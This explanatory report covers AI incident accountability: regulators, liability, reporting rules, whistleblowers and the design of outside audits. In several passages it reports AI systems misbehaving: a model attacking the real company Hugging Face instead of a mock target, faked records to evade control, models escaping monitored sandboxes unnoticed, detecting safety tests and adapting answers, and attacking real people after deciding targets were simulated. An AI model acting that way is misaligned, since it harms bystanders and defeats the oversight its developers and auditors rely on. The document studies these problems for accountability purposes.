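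In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. According to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), the agency had begun investigating that summer and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change its models' design.

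The FTC can use subpoenas to get the access that METR lacked, but it will look for violations of consumer law, which may not be the most important causes of an incident. Hugging Face was attacked as a bystander, not a customer, and the FTC would have a stronger case if a company had misled its customers about its safeguards. Even then, it usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It can obtain an order restricting the company's conduct and seek fines if the company breaks that order.

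State attorneys general can often seek penalties sooner under their own consumer laws. In August 2026, 15 of them told OpenAI that it might have broken state and federal law. Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) lists their demands that OpenAI preserve its evidence, not punish whistleblowers, and stop the tests that led to the attack until it showed it could run them safely. The last demand resembles a review board's power to suspend a study, except that the attorneys general would need a court to enforce it.

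Criminal law fits these incidents poorly. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Straight Arrow in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking is a crime only if someone does it knowingly, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. A prosecutor would have to find a person with the necessary intent, which is difficult when staff asked a model to attack a mock target and it attacked a real one instead.

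### Who compensates the injured

Fines usually go to the government, so an injured person normally has to sue for compensation. In a negligence claim, she must show that the company owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused her a kind of harm that the law compensates. In a product liability claim, she must show that a manufacturing fault, an unsafe design or a missing warning made the product defective, and that the defect injured her. In design cases, many American courts ask whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer design.

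AI makes both claims harder to prove. The company has most of the evidence, the same model may answer differently each time, and the user or a criminal may have contributed to the harm. Courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product.

The clearest jury verdict came in August 2025, when a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash in 2019. The driver was using Tesla's Autopilot system and had looked away from the road to find his phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Evidence was a problem here too, because the plaintiffs had to hire an expert to recover crash data that Tesla had said it could not find.

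Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI chatbots, and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others, so no appeals court will review that ruling.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and that its design was defective. OpenAI denied causing his death, arguing that he had got around its safeguards and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. To settle causation, a jury would have to decide how much his conversations with ChatGPT contributed to a death that may have had several causes.

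A business in Hugging Face's position would face different obstacles. OpenAI's most capable attacking model was an internal one that it had never sold, so product liability would be hard to apply. A negligence claim is more promising, but American courts often refuse to compensate financial losses when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes treating the development of some advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. A developer would then have to pay for the resulting harm no matter how careful it had been.

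A new European Union directive makes some claims easier for products sold from 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect if a company fails to disclose relevant evidence. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, so a company like Hugging Face could not use it. Wherever victims sue, they will recover little if the developer has neither the money nor the insurance to pay.

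### Who has to report an incident

Investigators, prosecutors and victims can act only if they know something happened. An airline must notify the NTSB immediately of accidents and certain serious incidents. AI developers generally have more time to report, and they are required to report fewer near misses.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation rules | Accidents, and listed incidents such as a failure of the flight controls | Immediately |
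| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar incidents to California | 72 hours |

How the rules define a serious incident matters more than their reporting deadlines. The EU AI Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, concludes that only the last of these categories could plausibly cover the attack on Hugging Face. The Code is somewhat broader because it also sets a deadline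 for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

SB 53 mostly covers incidents that injure someone or involve a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could dispute whether the faked records met that test. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, used the attack to argue for better duties to share information. A simpler rule would require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to a real system, even if no one can yet measure the damage.

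Aviation regulators also encourage people to report their own mistakes. Pilots and controllers can send confidential reports to a system run by NASA, and the FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report promptly. AI companies could have a similar scheme for near misses, as long as it did not protect them from liability when they hurt someone.

### When employees speak up

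Employees may be the only people who know that a company has failed to report something. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. It also requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. The United States had no equivalent federal AI law in September, when ARI and other groups wrote to the Senate asking for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. They described whistleblower protection as a further measure that deserved Congress's attention.

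Such protections are hard to apply when an employee speaks to an outsider who is not an official. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

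The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while raising a legitimate concern. Outsiders cannot judge without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. The case exposes a gap in SB 53, which protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to outside evaluators such as METR. If companies are going to rely on outside evaluators, the law could protect employees who answer their questions honestly, while still letting a company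 punish someone who leaks secrets for other reasons.

If a review board had had authority over the tests, it might have prevented some of the harm to Hugging Face. It could have refused to let OpenAI resume the tests after the security incident on 5 July until somebody understood what the agents had been doing. But it could not have paid for the damage, just as a board that suspends a drug trial cannot pay an injured patient's medical bills.

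## What can outside auditors find out about an AI company?

Auditors can examine a company without waiting for something to go wrong, and they can learn things that its public statements leave out. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though not yet twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which the company was less sure. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, the nonprofit that studied the Hugging Face attack, read the private version and calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

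The public statement was defensible because 1.97 is less than 2, but "about two" would have been more informative. Only someone with access to the private figures could have pointed this out.

### Testing a model, checking a claim, auditing a company

Outside checks differ greatly in what they can reveal, though people often call them all audits. The simplest is a test of a model, which shows what the model does under the test's conditions. METR published summaries of such tests, carried out before deployment, on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

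Outside auditors can check whether the evidence supports a company's claims. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its evidence included a survey of how its staff used the models. METR (2026) found that the survey showed little about the overall risk, partly because the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

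An audit of a company covers its systems and practices as well as its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors examine the whole organisation because a model can do harm that no test of it would predict. For example, someone might steal the model, or staff might use it internally without adequate monitoring.

Outside auditors can check whether a company would notice if its model misbehaved, which tests of the model's behavior cannot show. METR has done parts of this work. In early 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, done with a colleague from Redwood Research, that also found new weaknesses.

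### From scope to follow-up

The first step in an audit is to set its scope. Brundage and colleagues propose four kinds of risk for audits to cover: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. One audit need not cover all four, but a company can make itself look safer by narrowing the questions auditors examine. OpenAI's terms for the Hugging Face investigation, for instance, barred METR from examining the earlier incidents in training.

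Auditors need access to models, records and staff. Brundage and colleagues propose giving them material on how the company trains its models and divides its computing power, and records of its decisions. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Brinsa reports that from 12 August to 29 October the company gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with researchers who could explain them. This was more than METR had expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models themselves.

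With this material, METR could compare different kinds of evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these answers little weight, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run. It also looked at an index that combines the models' scores on many tests, which rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

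Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised them. The index figure had a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under different assumptions about how task difficulty was distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Careful auditors with unusual access could therefore say that research had probably sped up, but not whether the change was slight or dramatic.

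Before auditors publish, the company normally gets a chance to correct factual errors and protect its secrets. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose this and identify which conclusions depended on the hidden evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's directors and, in some cases, to regulators. This would help because the public would no longer have to rely on the auditors alone.

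Someone must also check later whether the company fixed the problems. After its review of the February report, METR recommended larger staff surveys with better questions, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR could publish another review if the revision fell short, but it could not force Anthropic to revise the report. Brundage and colleagues add that every finding should state its assumptions and expire when those assumptions no longer hold.

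### Four levels of confidence

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that anyone who learns a developer has "passed an audit" can know how thorough the audit was. The levels range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks that could withstand deception.

| Level | What the auditors rely on | What they can judge | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
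| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best existing practice, recommended as a starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | Risks across the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions about what the company has told them | The full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible |
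| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to rule out significant deception by the company | The same, even if the company is trying to mislead them | Not yet feasible |

The upper levels are so demanding because a company might deceive its auditors. Auditors usually have to assume that the logs they receive are complete and that the model they test is the one the company uses. A dishonest company could exploit both assumptions. To rule this out, auditors would need ways to verify what is running on the company's computers without taking its word for it and without exposing the model to theft. Brundage and colleagues call for research and pilot projects to develop such methods.

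Even the lower levels require things that barely existed in January 2026, when there were too few qualified auditors, no settled quality standards and weak incentives for companies to take part. The paper also recommends legal protection for researchers who investigate in good faith and a body to supervise the auditors. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models and would probably gain work from its recommendations. That is a reason to be careful about how much auditing they recommend, but describing what auditors cannot yet do goes against their interest.

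### METR's verdict on Anthropic's risk report

METR's review of another part of Anthropic's August report, on misalignment, shows how much an auditor can learn from documents alone. Misalignment is a model's tendency to pursue aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rested its case on eight claims. One was that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. Others were that the misalignment Anthropic knew about would do little harm, that it was very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining danger. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026. Its previous report had rated this risk "very low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

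*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment in October. The reviewers had read only the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the company's checks.

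Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to make its models behave well. Developers are working hard to make models more capable, and if limited ability is the main protection, each improvement removes some of it.

Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. If those methods find no higher risk, that gives little reassurance, even if the risk is probably low.

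Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made METR more worried, because they led its reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even expert readers of the public report could not have known this. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an earlier review in which Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts. This is useful because a reviewer who sees both can tell whether the cuts only protect secrets or also make the company look better.

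In its October review, METR relied entirely on what Anthropic had written, much as a university review board relies largely on what the researcher submits. But a board that found a safety argument far from adequate could refuse approval until the researcher produced a better one, whereas METR could only publish its opinion while the models stayed in use.

Reviewers with more evidence can disagree more precisely. That autumn, METR used its wider access to examine what the August report said about automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold by mid-July. It would have been hard for an outsider to make that case from the public report alone.

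### Assessors with a desk in the company

Most outside reviewers see what a company chooses to send them. An embedded assessor works inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and can come across things that nobody thought to send. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that such assessors can watch models develop during training, follow the decisions about them and talk directly to staff. It also says that no standards yet exist for what assessors should see or how they should report.

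In October 2026 Anthropic gave this kind of access to six people from METR. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that they have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The company encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see that evidence and report their conclusions.

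METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and the company has given up the right to veto them. Anthropic can demand redactions only in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. These terms are much better than those of the earlier work, when Anthropic could redact anything not already public. How much METR can publish will still depend heavily on how broadly the company interprets the categories, since evidence about the speed of its research might also reveal something about its models' design.

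OpenAI spread the work across more organisations. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced agreements with METR and three others: Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, which studies models' inner workings. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

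| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| What they can see | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors see | What each organisation's agreed scope covers |
| Who decides to publish | METR, with no company veto | The assessors |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information |

Using several organisations helps because Goodfire might find a problem inside a model that Apollo missed when testing its behaviour. But an assessor with a fixed scope may not be able to follow a problem from one part of the company to another. The two redaction rules also give the companies different amounts of freedom to remove findings, because a company can describe almost anything unflattering as confidential. And a delay of a few weeks could mean a warning appears after the model has gone on sale.

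Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few people and is too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. The rules for accountants would probably disqualify an auditor with such ties.

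Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms, and the lack of a veto answers part of the criticism. METR was also willing to call the risk report inadequate, which is evidence of some independence. But the point about authority stands, because Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, raised a more practical concern in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), saying that assessors need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

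Embedded assessors also depend on people being willing to talk to them. Employees at OpenAI may hesitate, since one of the three researchers it dismissed in October said the problem was how he had communicated with METR. A company that opens its systems also has to trust its assessors' security, and an organisation that holds secrets from several frontier developers is an attractive target. METR (2026) reported that thieves stole a key to its accounts for public models in March, and that attackers probed its systems in May and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

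### What the tests themselves can miss

Even with full access, auditors would find AI difficult to test, partly because tests become less informative as models improve. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, meaning that models now do so well on them that the scores no longer distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one. Auditors then have to build harder tests or rely on softer evidence, such as surveys and interviews.

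The system under test also changes. A developer may adjust the model, the software around it or the filters that block dangerous requests, and users may find new ways of using it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend continuous automated checks for the parts that change fastest, a fresh review after any major release or serious incident, and occasional deep studies of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions. Even the company can miss a change. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in the filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons.

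Auditors can watch what a model does over time, but this is becoming harder too. Companies often use one AI model to monitor another by checking its actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. The monitor cannot read any reasoning that the model doesn't write down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) gives some of the figures. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the study managed only problems that would take about six minutes.

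AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The figure leaves out the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to try, so it measures the model's ability to escape rather than its willingness. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, but an auditor relying on its records would have missed many of the simpler ones.

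The most awkward problem is that models can recognise a test. In one of AISI's pre-release evaluations, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often recognise tests too, and that a model that does so may give the answers its evaluators expect.

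When a model suspects it is being tested and behaves well, auditors cannot tell whether it would also behave well with nobody watching. The suspicion alone doesn't show that the model behaved differently, since it might suspect a test almost everywhere, including in real work, and act the same in both. A university review board doesn't really face this problem, because the written plan it judges doesn't change in response to being read.

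Models can also behave worse because they think they are in a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident during an AISI hacking evaluation in which the older Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. When they recreated the situation in simulations, the model frequently used invalid reasoning to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, and recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning suggests that it thought nothing was real.

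More realistic tests would help, since inconsistent data or odd responses from software can reveal that a model is being tested. Auditors can also study tamper-proof records of a model's ordinary work. Those records are inside companies, which is a strong argument for placing assessors there.

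## Who should choose, pay and license the auditors?

METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack. But if governments make audits compulsory for every frontier developer, much of the work will go to firms that depend on audit fees. An auditor hired by the company it audits can lose future contracts by reporting bad news. The company can also choose a firm known for leniency, without ever asking for a false report.

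Credit-rating agencies are the standard example of what can go wrong when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities paid agencies to grade those securities, and could go to another agency if they disliked the grade. Many securities with top grades later collapsed. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies of such agencies. In one, an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team closer to the business. The other compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. Both findings are consistent with fees affecting judgement, though neither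 proves that anyone deliberately inflated a grade.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from an experiment that Duflo and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required many highly polluting plants to be audited every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the regulator.

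The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable, even though the system had sensible formal safeguards. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could lose their certification for filing false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

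The experiment covered 473 plants around two large cities and ran through the audit years 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed about half the plants under a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
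- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to these back-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges back-check a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect it. For soot and other airborne particles, auditors had reported 93 percent of these plants as within the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59 percent above it. Auditors had reported readings just under the limit for nearly three-quarters of the plants, where the numbers would look plausible. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal.

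The new system cut such false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Some false reporting remained, since auditors under the new system still reported suspiciously many particle readings just below the limit.

About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings normally vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above it. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system enlarge the estimate, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers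 cap the highest readings. The effect is moderate, but few studies of auditing show any effect on the harm that audits are meant to prevent.

### What carries over to AI

An AI developer that picks and pays its auditor has the same conflict of interest as a textile mill that does so, because it can reward leniency. Many proposals for AI rely on certifying auditors and threatening to withdraw the certificate, but Gujarat's auditors invented readings even though its original system had both safeguards.

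Back-checks would be harder to use for AI. A second inspector can measure the same chimney ten days later and expect a comparable number, but no instrument measures the risk that a model will cause a catastrophe, so two honest and competent auditors could reach different conclusions. A second team could still do narrower checks, such as rerunning a sample of tests or confirming that a promised safeguard is switched on. Accuracy bonuses should cover only work that can be checked this way, because paying auditors to agree on matters of judgement would encourage them to guess what their colleagues will say.

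Random assignment needs a good supply of auditors. More firms wanted to join the Gujarat scheme than it could use, but few organisations can yet audit a frontier developer. A lottery among four or five of them would sometimes pick one with close ties to the developer, or one that knows a lot about deceptive models but little about computer security.

The experiment also depended on a regulator that acted on what it learned. In the year before the experiment began, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of roughly a tenth of the plants. A plant owner who expected an honest report therefore had a strong reason to clean up. If the worst penalty is a fine that a frontier developer can easily afford, more honest audits might produce better reports without changing what the company does.

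Even honest auditors in Gujarat visited on dates the plants knew in advance, so a plant could run its filters only for the visit. AI models that recognise a test create a similar problem, and changing who pays the auditor will not solve it.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The researchers also warn that the results may not apply in other industries. For AI, the experiment is strong evidence against letting companies choose and pay their auditors without further checks, but weaker evidence for any particular replacement.

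### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can go wrong in a law about AI. Since July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion has had to hire an independent auditor every year to check the tool for racial and gender bias. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

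For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from only 18 employers, about 5 percent, and notices to candidates from only 13.

Nobody can tell how many of the others broke the law, because it largely lets each employer decide whether its software is covered. A tool counts only if the employer relies on it alone, gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one of them would need an audit. A missing report might mean that the employer has no such tool, that it considers its tool exempt, or that it is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

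Employers also have a reason not to publish a bad audit. The law doesn't forbid the use of a biased tool, but the audit could help someone bring a discrimination case under other laws, and that could cost the employer far more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day. American regulators use a rule of thumb that each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's rate is exactly four-fifths of the men's. Nearly all the ratios in the published audits were above four-fifths, which may be because employers with worse results didn't publish them.

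In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found further weaknesses in 116 audits that employers, software vendors and auditors had published by November 2024. Many audits lacked data on some applicants' race or sex, and the team calculated that tools that appeared to pass the four-fifths test could fail it once those applicants were accounted for. The city kept no central collection, so the team spent hundreds of hours looking for reports. Some employers or auditors had posted a new audit at the old one's web address, erasing the earlier results.

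The city's enforcement was poor as well. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, summarises a December 2025 review by the state comptroller, who audits public bodies. The city department responsible had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints to start investigations, but 75 percent of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. It had also failed to consult the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

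In Gujarat the auditors were the main problem, and better incentives largely fixed it. New York's law let employers decide whether it applied to them, and the agency enforcing it missed most of the problems in the cases it reviewed, so even a perfectly independent auditor would have made little difference. An audit law for frontier developers needs a clear test of who is covered, a public register of reports, and officials who can recognise a bad audit.

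### Licensed verifiers

Several American proposals would have governments license private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check AI systems against publicly set goals. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

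The nonprofit Fathom has spent two years developing a model of independent verification, which it describes in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The government decides what outcomes AI systems must achieve, such as not helping people build weapons, and licensed organisations compete to check whether systems achieve them. AI companies can choose to take part in return for a trusted mark and "legal clarity". In an open market like this, the developer would normally choose and pay its verifier.

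Private verifiers can hire engineers at salaries that a government agency would struggle to match, and they can replace an outdated test without waiting for new legislation. Licensing also gives the government leverage over verifiers, because it can revoke a licence. The Foundation for American Innovation expects each verifier to build a track record, which should reward good work.

A track record can also help bad auditors. Duflo and colleagues point out that a reputation for leniency won business when plants chose their own auditors. Fear of collapse did not stop the accounting firm Arthur Andersen from approving the books of the energy company Enron, though the advocacy group Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites Andersen's later collapse as proof that a single fraud can destroy an auditor. Competition between verifiers therefore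 works only as well as the licensing agency can spot the lenient ones, and New York's experience suggests that this takes more skill than legislators tend to assume.

The meaning of "legal clarity" is the most disputed part of the model. In the strongest version, a verified company would be immune from some lawsuits. In a milder version, courts would presume the company had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. In the mildest, the company could show its certificate to a jury as one piece of evidence among others.

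The case for protection is that a voluntary scheme has to offer companies something, and that nobody knows what a court will consider reasonable care in training a frontier model. A company that has met a public standard can fairly say it did what the government wanted. But immunity would leave victims to bear the losses from a verifier's mistakes, and it would give companies a strong reason to look for the most lenient verifier. The mildest version of protection seems safest, since it rewards a company for a good audit while still letting people the company has harmed sue. If governments made verification compulsory, they would have much less need to offer protection.

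Verifiers may want their own protection from lawsuits. A draft federal bill would have given them a liability shield, according to *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* from IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. A shield could stop a developer from suing over an honest report. But if it also blocked claims by people who relied on a careless report, verifiers would lose one of their main reasons to be thorough.

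### What the laws and bills require

Illinois has the first American law that requires outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audit duty does not begin until January 2028 and has no equivalent in California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

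Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers the same large developers as California's SB 53. Its thresholds for revenue and computing power leave much less room for argument than New York City's definition of a hiring tool, though a company that built a powerful model with less computing power could fall below them.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but an auditor that hopes to be rehired next year still has a reason to please the developer. The auditor must have demonstrated competence and access to experts in frontier AI safety, but it does not need a licence.

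Illinois gives auditors good access. They can see everything reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, although the developer may make them read this material on its premises and forbid them to take notes. Their report must assess the company's internal controls and describe any material departures from the law's requirements. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. State officials also get a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions and must justify them as far as it can without revealing what they conceal. It must also keep the full version.

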